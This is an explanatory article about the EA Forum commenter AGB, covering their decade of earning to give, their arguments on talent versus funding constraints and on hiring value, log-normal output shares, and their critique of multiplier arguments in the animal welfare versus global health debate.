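# AGB's arguments on the EA Forum about funding, causes and longtermism

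## Who AGB is on the EA Forum and what they have funded

AGB is the username of a long-standing commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board. They work as a trader, and their household gives away nearly half of its income. AGB has written only a handful of posts but several hundred comments on other people's posts, where they make most of their arguments. They often discuss who should earn money for charity, what that money buys, and whether people alive today have a better claim on it than animals or the far future.

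Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Its members spend a lot of time on cause prioritisation, comparing problems to decide where money or work does the most good, and much of that argument happens publicly on the EA Forum. The Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry dates the site's launch to 2014 and its relaunch to 2018. A team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement, runs the site. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, a staff member describes a recent move to a new codebase. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma.

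Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large share of the income. People who do this usually choose global health charities with the help of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that makes recommendations based on evidence and cost-effectiveness. GiveWell says it has directed $2.6 billion to the organisations it recommends. One of them is the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which funds bed nets and is AGB's usual example of global health giving. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Much of AGB's writing responds to longtermists and people who prioritise animals who think the bed-net money should go elsewhere.

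### Checking other people's numbers

Around 2021, AGB's profile showed 2 posts, 259 comments and 1,939 karma. In many of those comments, AGB recalculates a figure from someone else's argument. When one user charted the karma of Forum posts over the years and found it rising, AGB pointed out that the 2018 relaunch had given some users double votes and introduced a "strong" upvote, and that as far as they knew nobody had re-weighted the old votes. One of AGB's own posts, from 2015, had stayed at about 10 points for most of the time since it was published, then gradually rose to 59.

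In another comment, AGB discussed how much of a field's output comes from its best people. Output often follows a log-normal distribution, which results from multiplying many independent factors and which textbooks class as heavy-tailed. AGB simulated several log-normal distributions and found that the top 1% accounted for between 1.02% and 9.5% of the total, depending on the spread. The exact share is 1 − Φ(2.326 − σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. This gives similar figures, 1.03% at σ = 0.01 and 9.2% at σ = 1. Readers therefore learn very little about how much the top performers matter from the label "heavy-tailed" alone.

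A case from 2025 shows the same habit, and also shows AGB getting ahead of the evidence. Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, the text of a talk by an AI safety researcher, used a graph on which the US economy grew by about 55% between 2000 and 2022 and the EU's by about 35%. AGB replied that most of this gap was population. The US population had grown by roughly 20% in that time and the EU's by 5%. Divide out the American population growth, put the European figure in its place, and the result is:

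1.55 / 1.2 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36

If the US population had grown at Europe's rate, the American economy would have grown by 36%, against Europe's actual 35%. Growth per head was about 29% in both. This arithmetic doesn't explain why either economy grew as it did, but it removes most of the puzzle the graph seemed to pose. The Centre for European Reform's *Why Europe should not worry about US out-performance* provides independent support. It covers a shorter period, from 2010, and finds that the US grew 8% more than the EU in total, but that the difference per head is much smaller because the American population grew faster.

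AGB's comment also claimed that productivity, the value that an hour of work produces, had moved almost in step in the US, France and Germany. AGB wrote that they had never seen data behind the popular idea that regulation was opening up a gap. Another user soon replied with reports containing such data. One of them, by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, attributes 72% of the gap in GDP per head between the EU and the US to productivity and 28% to hours worked. One reader wondered whether AGB's comment, which this reply corrected, had collected more "changed my mind" votes than any other in the Forum's history.

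AGB edited the original comment to admit that they might have rushed the point, and then compared the sources. Every source they found put Germany's current productivity between 1% and 8% below that of the US, but the figures for the 1990s differed widely. Our World in Data has Germany 6% behind in 1995, while the OECD's figures imply that it was more than 10% ahead. For the EU as a whole, two graphs both put productivity now at about 82% of the American level, but one has it at 74% in the 1990s and the other at 95%. One graph therefore shows Europe catching up over thirty years while the other shows it falling behind, and AGB wrote that they did not know how to choose.

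In a later comment they thought they had found the reason. Some series value each year's output at that year's prices, and others value every year at the prices of one later year. Computer chips and software were expensive in 1995 and became cheap, so using later prices lowers the past output of a country that made a lot of them and makes its growth since then look faster. AGB's summary of this, drafted with Claude, an AI model, cites the World Bank's revisions as a sign of the effect: each new edition raises France's past GDP per head relative to America's, by close to ten percentage points for the early 1990s, while the most recent figure stays at around 72% to 75%.

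The economist Paul Krugman, in *Europe v America*, explains the pattern the same way. America grows faster in base-year prices, but the relative size of the two economies does not change after adjusting for what money buys in each place. *Degrowth would make Europeans into "Europoors"*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, lists Draghi, Philippe Aghion, Luis Garicano and Antonin Bergeaud among those who think Europe is falling behind, with Krugman and Brad DeLong on the other side. So AGB's population calculation holds, but economists still dispute their productivity claim. AGB's fallback claim is more modest and harder to refute. Unless American-style rules would push German productivity well above the American level, they could not close the gap in GDP per head, a factor of about 1.2, without Germans working more hours.

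### The giving record

In November 2023 AGB published a retrospective on ten years of earning to give. The figures below are self-reported, and AGB warns that they rounded freely.

In 2010 AGB saw a television programme featuring Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who was donating everything he earned above £18,000 a year and gently encouraging others to give 10%. AGB liked him but assumed the idea would never catch on. Two years later, an internship in finance raised AGB's estimate of what they could earn from about £50,000 a year to about £200,000. When they left university in 2013, they took the pledge of Giving What We Can, an organisation Ord had co-founded, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities. AGB pledged 20% and hoped to give far more.

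Over the decade the household donated £1.5m, or 46% of its gross income. About £700,000 went on taxes, £550,000 on spending and £550,000 into savings and pensions. These amounts total £3.3m, of which £1.5m is a little over 45%, so the figures are roughly consistent. AGB puts the household's income in the top 1% for the UK and its spending at around the 90th percentile, and the gap between the two funds the donations. AGB estimates that they could have retired by 2023 if they hadn't donated.

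Four recipients received close to £250,000 each, about two thirds of the total between them:

- Giving What We Can
- 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good
- AMF
- funds that GiveWell manages, most recently its Top Charities Fund

About 50% of AGB's donations went to global poverty (roughly £750,000), 45% to community building, which means enlarging the movement and the number of people who give (£675,000), and 5% to other causes (£75,000). Any direct gifts to animal charities or to work on the long-term future, two causes AGB also argues about, would have to fit within that 5%. The global poverty donations show how far AGB has acted on their case for global health, which is covered later.

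The split is for the decade as a whole, not for any single year. AGB moved their community-building money around as other funders came and went. In *AMA*, a December 2024 thread where they took questions from Forum users, they explained that the 80,000 Hours gifts date from 2014 to 2018, when it was closer to a fast-growing startup than an institution, and that most of the Giving What We Can money arrived as that organisation was starting up again in 2021. They also mentioned a fifth cluster of about £150,000 to Ambitious Impact (AIM), which helps found new charities, and to its predecessors and offshoots. A user asked which donations had the highest expected value in retrospect, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. AGB named either 80,000 Hours in 2014 or Charity Science, the group that eventually became AIM, in 2015. Both were small at the time, and AGB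 recalled that their gifts made up more than 15% of each organisation's budget.

An older comment by AGB gives part of the reason for putting nearly half the money into a movement rather than bed nets. In its invented example, a year spent recruiting produces two years of work by other people on some cause. Five years later you conclude that a different cause is ten times better, and only a quarter of your recruits follow you there. That leaves six months of their work, but at ten times the value it is worth five years on the old cause, compared with the one year you would have worked yourself. On these numbers, recruiting is worse only if fewer than one recruit in twenty switches. The example depends on the new cause really being better and on recruits staying in the movement long enough to change their minds. AGB offered no data for either, but said they found attrition high enough to reverse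 the result implausible.

AGB estimates in the *AMA* that they spend about 50 hours a year deciding where to give. Roughly half of that goes on checking whether the considerations behind their choice of causes have changed, for instance because a big new funder has moved into an area. The other half goes on particular opportunities.

### Joining the community and stepping back

AGB had read GiveWell's work before speaking to anyone in the EA community, and they recommend that route to others. They joined the community to guard against a danger that critics of earning to give had described early on, rather than to learn how to do good. The columnist David Brooks had warned that people come to resemble those they spend their days with, so a person who joins a hedge fund to fight malaria becomes "more hedge fund, less malaria". AGB agrees that people come to resemble those around them, but replies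 that they can choose the company they keep outside work.

Almost nobody else AGB knew was giving away a significant share of their money. Relatives and neighbours regarded AGB's donations with friendly curiosity. In the EA community in 2014, AGB met people who gave more than they did and approved of their giving. AGB says much of the benefit was simply feeling less weird, and thinks it very unlikely that they would have given nearly as much without the community.

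They still consider drift a real risk. When a user in the *AMA* asked about investing now and donating later, AGB replied that their yearly risk of losing the wish to give is probably higher than the expected real return on shares. That defeats the usual argument for waiting, because the expected donation shrinks over time. With illustrative figures of 5% growth and a 6% chance of losing the wish to give each year, it shrinks by about 1% a year (1.05 × 0.94 ≈ 0.99).

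AGB says the community then changed. It put more and more effort into things AGB had little use for, such as networking for jobs, and they saw people get away with behaviour they found unacceptable. Other members also treated earning to give as increasingly odd, particularly in person, which took away the reason AGB had joined. If people thought AGB's money was worthless, AGB was tempted to keep it. They believe they gave in to this to some extent around 2021, and they distanced themselves somewhat from the community to stay motivated.

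This is one person's experience, and the replies to the retrospective include evidence for and against it. One reader, involved since about 2019, remembered the tone turning against earning to give for no obvious reason. Another noted that earning to give was the second most popular route to impact in a 2022 survey of the movement, excluding people who were still deciding. Both can be true if the negative tone came from the movement's leading organisations and the survey respondents were mostly other people. AGB's complaints are mostly about those organisations.

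In 2023 AGB noticed a distinct change of tone, even from those organisations, as various groups found they could not meet their funding needs, including urgent ones. The obvious background is the collapse of FTX in November 2022, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest funders. AGB avoided calling the change permanent.

In the *AMA* a year later, they sounded less hopeful. AGB noted that their retrospective had become the second most upvoted post in the Forum's history. (A later ranking also puts it second, with 704 points to the leader's 713.) People were mostly kind about their giving, especially online, and the movement's defenders would cite donations like theirs when outsiders attacked it. But some of those defenders, AGB wrote, had spent years trying to get them to stop earning to give, or at least to stop donating to GiveWell's charities. Any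 lives the donations save "aren't theirs [the defenders'] to claim". The pressure had hurt AGB's motivation, and they had dealt with it mainly by talking to those people less.

AGB named nobody, so an outsider cannot check the accusation. They want the movement to keep raising questions that might upset people's life choices. They object only to praise from people who privately think those choices are dumb, and pointed out that these people could say nothing instead. They understand why it happens, since donors have money and many people in EA are looking for funding, and they suspect that much richer donors have the same complaint. They suggested that people who earn to give look to each other for support and rely less on the wider movement.

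## Earning to give, hiring and grantmaking

An organisation is funding constrained if more money would help it more than more suitable people would, and talent constrained if the reverse is true. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference page on the Forum, illustrates this with two organisations of ten staff each. One has $5m a year and has spent a year failing to find anyone suitable to hire. The other has under $1m, can barely cover its costs, and cannot afford to hire the talented people who ask it for work. If most of the organisations that matter resemble the first, many people who earn to give should think about working for a charity instead. EA's main careers advisers argued for years that most do resemble the first, but AGB thinks this understated the value of money.

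### The case that EA lacked people

In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), 80,000 Hours called the EA movement's focus on money one of its more serious mistakes. It said that a cause lacks a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than a donation equal to their salary. Its evidence came mostly from people running organisations. GiveWell would recommend any new charity that met its criteria, giving it access to tens of millions of dollars. Funders of AI safety research had money but too few researchers to fund. Most groups building the EA community found hiring harder than fundraising.

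80,000 Hours also responded to donors who pointed to AMF, which needs only a couple of people to run and can absorb millions. It said GiveWell picked AMF precisely because money was its bottleneck, so AMF is weak evidence of what good causes need in general. 80,000 Hours still recommended earning to give to two groups, both of which included AGB: people with a really good fit for quantitative trading, and people who were partway along the path and doing well.

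The message spread further than intended. In a 2018 follow-up, *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame for the confusion and said that causes lack specific skills rather than talent in general. EA organisations still reported the same imbalance. In a 2019 survey cited in *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, they rated their talent constraint at 3 out of 5 and their funding constraint at 1.

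In 2021 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, a sum that had grown by 37% a year since 2015. The movement had about 7,400 active members, and their number was growing more slowly. Todd illustrated the gap with round numbers. A fund of $50 billion can pay out 2%, or $1 billion, a year indefinitely. If EA donors employ 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each, they spend $225 million a year. That leaves $775 million a year without anyone in the movement to spend it on, which Todd called a funding overhang. He placed the overhang in longtermist work and community building, and thought it less obvious in global health.

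Most of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX and to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which gives mainly through Open Philanthropy. Todd's figures imply that FTX accounted for roughly $18 billion. Without that money, the same arithmetic still leaves an overhang of more than $300m a year, so the collapse of FTX does not by itself refute Todd's argument. But charities depend on the money that donors release each year, which Todd put at only $420m, about 1% of the total, so they can run out of money even while sympathetic donors hold billions in investments.

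### AGB's case for the money

In their 2023 retrospective, AGB asked critics of earning to give to compare donors with similar people who don't earn to give. Science and maths graduates of elite universities mostly spend their money on themselves and do little good in other ways. So a banker who donates would otherwise usually be a banker who doesn't donate, and only occasionally a doctor.

This works well against newspaper columnists but less well against 80,000 Hours, whose readers are trying to choose the job that does the most good and might actually become researchers. AGB offers those readers a point about fit. AGB likes trading, which resembles the games they play in their spare time, and before hearing of earning to give they thought they had to choose between being useful and miserable or happy and worthless. They doubt that even 20% of people who earn to give are longing for more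 meaningful work, and strongly suspect that those who are should stop earning to give. So AGB is defending people who would enjoy a lucrative job anyway, and isn't trying to persuade anyone else to take one.

They also describe a downside of the talent message that its proponents probably didn't foresee. AGB took the message seriously enough to prepare for a move into direct work. That would have cut their pay by well over half, and they wanted large savings first, so they saved more money that could otherwise have gone to charity. They had other reasons to save too, including an episode of burnout in 2018. They never made the move, and by 2023 they planned to shift back towards donating, partly because many things they thought should be fully funded were not.

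A user in the December 2024 *AMA* asked whether the median EA should try earning to give, or at least an ordinary job while donating significantly, early in their career. AGB leaned strongly towards yes for the median person who fills in the EA survey, but towards no for the median student or early-career attendee at one of the movement's main conferences, with an "entirely guessed" figure of around 35%. The conferences select for people with skills that important causes can use directly. AGB had no clear view about Forum readers, who fall somewhere in between.

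AGB argues that few people in their early twenties know what they will turn out to be good at. Employers make some effort to put people where they fit because bad hires are expensive, while a careers adviser or a friendly older member of the movement loses nothing by misjudging it. AGB therefore suggests getting a second opinion from someone with something at stake before making any life-altering decision. They have also watched many people fail to find an "impactful" job straight out of university and leave the movement without writing about it, which makes the path look safer than it is. Todd's own rough count also suggests the path is risky, with about 240 suitable openings a year for perhaps 1,000 people early in their careers who wanted one.

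### What a hire is worth

EA organisations have sometimes valued their staff at very large sums. Todd wrote that an extra person who fitted a leadership role, such as a grantmaker or the head of a big project, would typically be worth as much as a new donor giving over $3m a year, and often over $10m. For junior and supporting roles, the range was $400,000 to $4m.

AGB thinks that such figures often measure the wrong thing. A hire is worth the lower of two amounts, what they produce and what it would cost to get someone like them. In the *AMA* they compared this to clean water, which is worth thousands of dollars a year to them. If a stranger turned up at the door offering a year's supply for $1,000, AGB would send them away, because the tap is far cheaper. An organisation that could attract more good people by paying more should value a hire at roughly the cost of doing so. AGB thinks this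 figure "struggles to make it out of low six figures", except for posts that need a rare combination of skills, such as senior leadership at central EA organisations. (Their questioner had asked about the gap between the person hired and the best person rejected, which is a narrower quantity than Todd's.)

Hiring one more person can cost much more than their salary. Suppose a charity pays ten people £60,000 each and has to offer £70,000 to fill an eleventh post. If it then raises everyone's pay to match, the new hire costs £170,000 a year, which is still far below $3m.

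AGB argues that organisations tend to overestimate the cost of talent because they only see the people who apply. People put off by the pay don't apply, and few admit that pay is the reason, since saying "I could do something more impactful but it won't pay me enough" is very low-status in EA. AGB, for example, would move to direct work for about £45,000 in ideal circumstances, but in practice would want between 125% and 250% of that, or roughly £56,000 to £113,000. A charity offering £50,000 would probably never learn that AGB had been available.

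80,000 Hours anticipated some of this in 2015. It accepted that money always converts into talent at some rate, but argued that the rate can be terrible. If a charity pays a computer scientist who doesn't care about the risks of AI to research them, it will struggle to tell whether the work is any good. Higher pay attracts more applicants, but not necessarily more people the charity can trust. AGB's rule allows for this. Once an organisation pays so much that raising salaries further would draw "sideways glances", AGB no longer calls it funding constrained. The cost of talent is then practically infinite, and only the value of the work matters. AGB thought Open Philanthropy might be in roughly that position. The remaining dispute is over how many trustworthy people another £20,000 in salary would attract, which an organisation could find out by advertising the higher salary and seeing who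 applies.

### Heavy tails

Another reason for paying almost anything for the right person is the belief that a few people produce most of the results. Daniel and Todd (2021) collected evidence on this in *How much does performance differ between people?* and reported that, among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% account for more than two thirds of the total market value.

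AGB ran the log-normal simulations described earlier as an objection to the term "heavy-tailed", which appeared 25 times in the post. In mathematics the term describes how slowly a distribution falls away at its far extreme, and not how much the top 1% produce. To find that share for a log-normal distribution, start with the top 1% of people, who are more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean of the logarithm of output, and weight everyone by what they produce. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the weighting moves the mean up by σ² and leaves the spread alone, so the cut-off now lies only 2.326 − σ standard deviations above the mean. The top 1% therefore produce a share of

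Φ(σ − 2.326)

of the total, which is the earlier formula in another form. AGB's figures, from simulations of 10,000 values, come out close to the exact ones:

| Variance of the logarithm (σ²) | Top 1% share, AGB's simulation | Top 1% share, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.28% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.22% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.2% |

The distribution in every row is heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. Yet in the positive half of a normal distribution, the standard example of thin tails, the top 1% hold about 3.5% of the total, more than in the first two rows. A log-normal distribution would need a variance of about 9 to match the Y Combinator figure. AGB also tested Todd's remark that multiplying two normally distributed factors, such as intelligence and effort, can produce heavy-tailed results. With two factors distributed like IQ scores, the top 1% produced 1.6% of the total.

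One of the authors replied that they agreed on the maths, and that a main goal of their last revision had been to get readers to ask "how heavy?" instead of "heavy or not?", evidently without full success. But they wanted to keep the term. They argued that people talk usefully about "exponential growth" even though an exponential curve can look like a straight line over a short stretch, and that someone who calls data log-normal usually means that it looks noticeably more lopsided than a normal distribution. AGB answered that they would also object to "exponential" if they kept seeing it mislead people, as they did with "heavy-tailed" in arguments that went straight from "these factors multiply" to "so we must attract the top 1%".

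The disagreement about wording is small, since AGB was very happy with the post's practical advice. It matters more for hiring that an employer gains from a lopsided distribution of results only if it can spot the best people beforehand. Start-up valuations reflect luck and markets in which the winner takes most, and Daniel and Todd found little direct evidence on whether performance that employers can predict is heavy-tailed in typical jobs.

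### Projects that can stop and recruits who can switch

Some people in EA would reject a new charity with a 40% chance of being twice as good as existing options and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, compared with 1 for existing options. AGB would very likely want the founders to start it anyway, as long as they can tell whether it is working and stop if it isn't.

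AGB gave no formula, but one is easy to write down. Suppose donors have N units of money, a trial costs one unit, and the trial shows reliably whether the charity works. If it does, all N units go to something twice as good. If it doesn't, the remaining N − 1 units go back to the existing options. The expected value is

0.4 × 2N + 0.6 × (N − 1) = 1.4N − 0.6

which is greater than N whenever N is more than 1.5. So the trial pays for itself as long as it uses less than two thirds of the money. With ten units, the donors can expect 13.4 units of good instead of 10, or instead of the 8 they would get by backing the charity regardless. AGB said they could imagine supporting projects with a naive value much lower than 0.8, and the formula supports this too. If the chance of success is only 10%, the trial is still worthwhile when it costs less than a ninth of the budget.

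All this depends on someone stopping the projects that fail. With ten units at stake and a 40% chance of success, donors come out ahead only if they catch at least 37% of the failures after the trial. AGB thinks cases where monitoring is basically impossible are pretty rare. That may be right, but people often fail to monitor when they could. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a Forum post, argues that donors keep funding failing charities because they lack a clear signal and hate to let down a favourite. According to *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, health programmes on the ground routinely track what they deliver, while policy and advocacy groups struggle the most. Founders have little reason to stop either. *What I didn’t expect about being a funder* calls it exceptionally rare for a nonprofit to close because its work wasn't effective enough, and names the Maternal Health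 Initiative as a case where the founders did it. The argument therefore relies on AGB's habit of giving "risky" money only to founders they trust to stop, which rules out a lot of founders.

AGB's recruitment example also depends on being able to change course. They wrote it in reply to *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, which argued against recruiting partly because your ideas will change and your recruits may not follow. In the example, a year of recruiting is worth five years of direct work, and recruiting breaks even if one recruit in twenty switches to the better cause.

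Even one in twenty is too strict, because it assigns no value to the recruits who keep working on the old cause. If a share s of the two years' work moves to the cause that is ten times better and the rest stays, the total is 2(1 − s) + 20s = 2 + 18s. That is at least twice the value of direct work, even if nobody switches. On these numbers, recruiting is worse than direct work only if most recruits drop out altogether or if it never produced two years of work.

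The original poster said the comment had changed their model a lot and edited the post to say so, but still concluded that recruiting was a bad way to deal with uncertainty, because recruits change their views only a little and a person who spends the year recruiting hardens their own opinions and loses time for thinking. Neither of them considered saving, which lets donors redirect all their money if they change their minds. If a year's donations could pay for a year of comparable work, a donor who saved them until the better cause turned up would get ten years' worth of work instead of five. AGB's example therefore supports waiting, although AGB mostly gives straight away.

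### One-off grants and burnout

AGB would rather fund institutions than give one-off grants to promising individuals. Such grants are common in EA, and in the *AMA* AGB calls the arrangement "pretty dysfunctional". Funders spend a lot of time on each application, and the process causes grantees a lot of heartache. Most people prefer a job to a contract, and AGB thinks even contractors have far better job security than people living from grant to grant. They also doubt that the results are good enough to make up for these problems. As they understand it, larger firms are generally more productive than small ones, up to sizes well beyond any EA organisation, because they spread their fixed costs and let people specialise.

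The case for small grants is that someone has to make them, and Todd noted that Open Philanthropy often couldn't pursue small individual grants. Todd compared medium-sized donors to the "angel" investors who back start-ups before the big funds will consider them. In a separate Forum discussion of job security, one user argued that the most secure workplaces, such as government offices and universities, are also the least productive per person. Another answered with research linking insecurity to worse work and worse health. AGB's own record also complicates their position, since the donations they rate highest in hindsight went to two small, young organisations. A one-off grant is about the easiest kind of funding to stop, which makes AGB's 40% charity worth trying for a donor but leaves grantees worried about losing their funding.

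AGB still makes such grants when they happen to know an opportunity much better than other funders do. AGB also thinks AIM reduces the problems about as well as anyone can.

AGB has a related complaint about how the movement treats the people it employs. They wrote in 2023 that EA talks about burnout a lot, but that many of its incentives push people towards it, and that burnout rates seemed to them higher than elsewhere. They gave no figures, and said good ones would be hard to get because most people who burn out prefer to move on and forget it, and newcomers hear mainly from those who succeeded. Their own burnout came from four separate difficulties at once, each of which they had thought they could handle. Its effects went far beyond the time off, because it changed the course of their career and therefore how much they could give.

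### Giving now, and the new money

Besides considering the risk of losing the wish to give, AGB occasionally looks back at their donations from five to ten years earlier and asks whether they would rather have invested the money and given it today. So far they have not come close to wishing they had waited, despite a long boom in share prices, because money was so scarce in the early years. They recommend an account of that period by Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill recalls that the Centre for Effective Altruism could pay its first staff only because he had lent it his life savings of £7,000.

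This is also the best answer to the puzzle about saving. Saving makes sense if a use of money ten times better comes along later, but in AGB's experience the better uses came earlier. They didn't assume this would continue. They wrote that whether they would feel the same way in 2034 about donations made in 2024 would depend mostly on what Good Ventures did with its money and how much money EA attracted from elsewhere.

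Both have since changed considerably. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would raise that year's allocation from $175m to $1 billion, calling the increase a one-off surge. It then joined GiveWell in a $276m grant to AMF for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

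*GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* argues that a large grant changes how much good the next donation to a charity does, and that it makes no sense to call the charity "full". AMF's work in the Congo is now fully funded at about 16 times GiveWell's benchmark for cost-effectiveness. If AMF's next project were 12 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, a donation would do a quarter less good than before, but still twice as much as at GiveWell's current minimum. On those figures, AGB's view that global health can use more money holds even after a very large influx.

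GiveWell's situation also gives the talent view some support. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell made $418m in grants in 2025 and expects the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion. Rapidly expanding its research capacity is one of GiveWell's two main goals. One donor on the Forum argued that GiveWell had taken in more than it granted in most of the past few years and would probably do so again. If so, another good researcher may be worth more to GiveWell than another donor, as 80,000 Hours said of GiveWell in 2015. Donors can avoid this bottleneck by giving directly to AMF.

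The other new source is the AI company Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) estimated that each was worth about $3.7 billion in January, which makes the pledges worth about $21 billion. By August, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worth $15.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). If the other six had kept pace, the pledges would have grown to about $87 billion, nearly twice Todd's total for the whole movement in 2021. Anthropic also has more than 2,500 employees, many of whom stand to become rich when it goes public.

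Nobody knows how much of this will reach the causes EA favours. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Amodei and others at the company have taken the Giving What We Can pledge, and expects EA to have an outsized influence on where the money goes. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes charities already talking to potential donors. But the value of the pledges depends on the share price of one company in a volatile industry, much as the money Todd counted in 2021 depended partly on FTX.

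The prospect of this money gives a donor like AGB a reason to donate sooner. In late 2025, Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher who usually gives away half his income, considered dipping into his savings for this reason. Programmes take time to grow, so a donation that prepares an organisation to use a large influx of money well is worth more before the money arrives. Independent donors may also matter more once it does. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* worries that charities will hesitate to do anything that might put off AI industry donors. A charity can more easily criticise an AI company if some of its budget comes from people who don't own shares in one.

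## Global health against animal welfare and other causes

In October 2024 the EA Forum held a debate week on whether an extra $100m would do more good in animal welfare or in global health. Most posts and most voters favoured animal welfare. AGB, who had given about half of their donations to global poverty, wrote one of the few posts on the other side. The post criticises a calculation that longtermists also use, but AGB stressed that this criticism does not by itself defeat the case for animal welfare.

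### The case for moving the money

The best-documented numbers come from corporate campaigns, in which activists press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, the Forum user titotal (2024) recalculated the cost-effectiveness of these campaigns. Past campaigns moved about 42 hens out of cages per dollar, and titotal assumed that future ones would be 60% as effective, moving about 25 hens per dollar. Each hen that moves avoids pain worth about 0.24 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a measure of illness and early death in which one DALY is the loss of a year of healthy life. So $1,000 averts about 6,000 chicken DALYs, though converting these into human DALYs is the hard part.

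Rethink Priorities (RP), a research organisation, had tried to do this by estimating each species' "welfare range", the distance between the best and worst feelings it can have. RP looked for traits that might track how intensely an animal feels. Painful heat, for example, changes a human's heart rate about twice as much as a chicken's. After allowing for a roughly 20% chance that chickens feel nothing, RP estimated the chicken's welfare range at 0.332 of a human's, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.869. Multiplying 6,014 chicken DALYs by 0.332 gives about 2,000 human DALYs per $1,000, around 100 times as many as AMF averts.

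| Use of $1,000 | DALYs averted, RP's weights | DALYs averted, neuron counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 1,996 | 17 |
| Campaigns for broilers (chickens raised for meat) | 246 | 2.2 |
| AMF | about 20 | about 20 |

Using neuron counts as a measure of moral weight, which RP rejects, would eliminate the lead, because a chicken has about 250 million neurons and a human has 86 billion. RP's weights assume hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, and they count equal amounts of welfare equally, whoever experiences them. The result also depends on how bad pain is. Most of the benefit to hens comes from avoiding "disabling" pain, and RP values a year of that at 2 to 10 DALYs. Estimates in the debate ranged from 35 to 1,500 times AMF, even though they shared most of their sources. titotal traced the highest, by the Forum writer Vasco Grilo, mainly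 to pain weights about ten times RP's.

Ariel Simnegar's *The Marginal $100m Would Be Far Better Spent on Animal Welfare* (2024) argues that you can doubt RP's weights and still favour animals. The researcher Carl Shulman, for example, was not persuaded by the weights but still preferred extra animal welfare work to Open Philanthropy's other near-term grants, because so few people fund it. Open Philanthropy gave global health six times as much as animal welfare, while saying that its estimates of the two differed by less than a factor of ten. Simnegar could not see how those estimates justified the split.

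### Why the average ratio misleads

AGB's reply, *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed* (2024), is about how people reason from ratios like these. Suppose option B is more than 100 times as good as option A under some odd but not crazy assumptions. If you give those assumptions at least a 1% chance, B seems better overall even if it is worthless when they are false, as long as it does no harm in that case. AGB calls this the multiplier argument, and has seen people use it for both animal welfare and longtermism, usually with global health as option A.

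AGB illustrates the problem by imagining two identical options. Each has a 50% chance of being worth 1 unit per dollar and a 50% chance of being worth 1,000, independently of the other.

| Chance | A | B | B/A | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | −999 |

The average ratio makes B look overwhelmingly better:

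E(B/A) = 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.001 ≈ 250.5

The average difference, which is what a donor actually gains by switching, is nothing:

E(B − A) = 0.25 × 999 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 999 = 0

The average of A/B is also 250.5, so a donor who followed the ratio would switch to B and then straight back to A. The average ratio overstates the gain because B is worth a thousand times as much as A only in the world where A is worth almost nothing. Weighting each world by how much A is worth there gives a ratio that does track the gain, since E(B)/E(A) = E[A × (B/A)]/E(A). The top row's share of the weight then drops from a quarter to 1 in 2,002, and the average is exactly 1.

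Mathematicians call this the two envelopes problem. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. If yours holds X, the other holds either 2X or X/2, which averages 1.25X, so you should apparently swap, and then swap again by the same reasoning. But X is the smaller sum when the other envelope holds 2X and the larger sum when it holds X/2, so the amount of money you could gain by swapping equals the amount you could lose.

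The multiplier argument works when A is worth the same under every set of assumptions, because E(B/A) is then E(B) divided by a constant. AGB thinks this is close enough to true for many comparisons, especially within a single worldview.

AGB reports that the objection they hear most from long-standing members of the movement is that animals don't count at all. Jeff Kaufman, who holds a similar view, outlined his reasons in the comments. He thinks a very simple nervous system can register pain, in the sense of learning to do less of something, without anyone being there to suffer, and he finds most of the supposed evidence of animal consciousness too easy to reproduce in a simple system. He said he would not argue the details, because a proper defence would take about two months of full-time work. Michael St Jules, who writes about animal ethics on the Forum, asked him about an experiment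 by Carey and Fry (1995). Pigs learned to press one lever repeatedly when a drug made them anxious and to alternate between two levers otherwise. They then pressed the one lever repeatedly when something else made them anxious.

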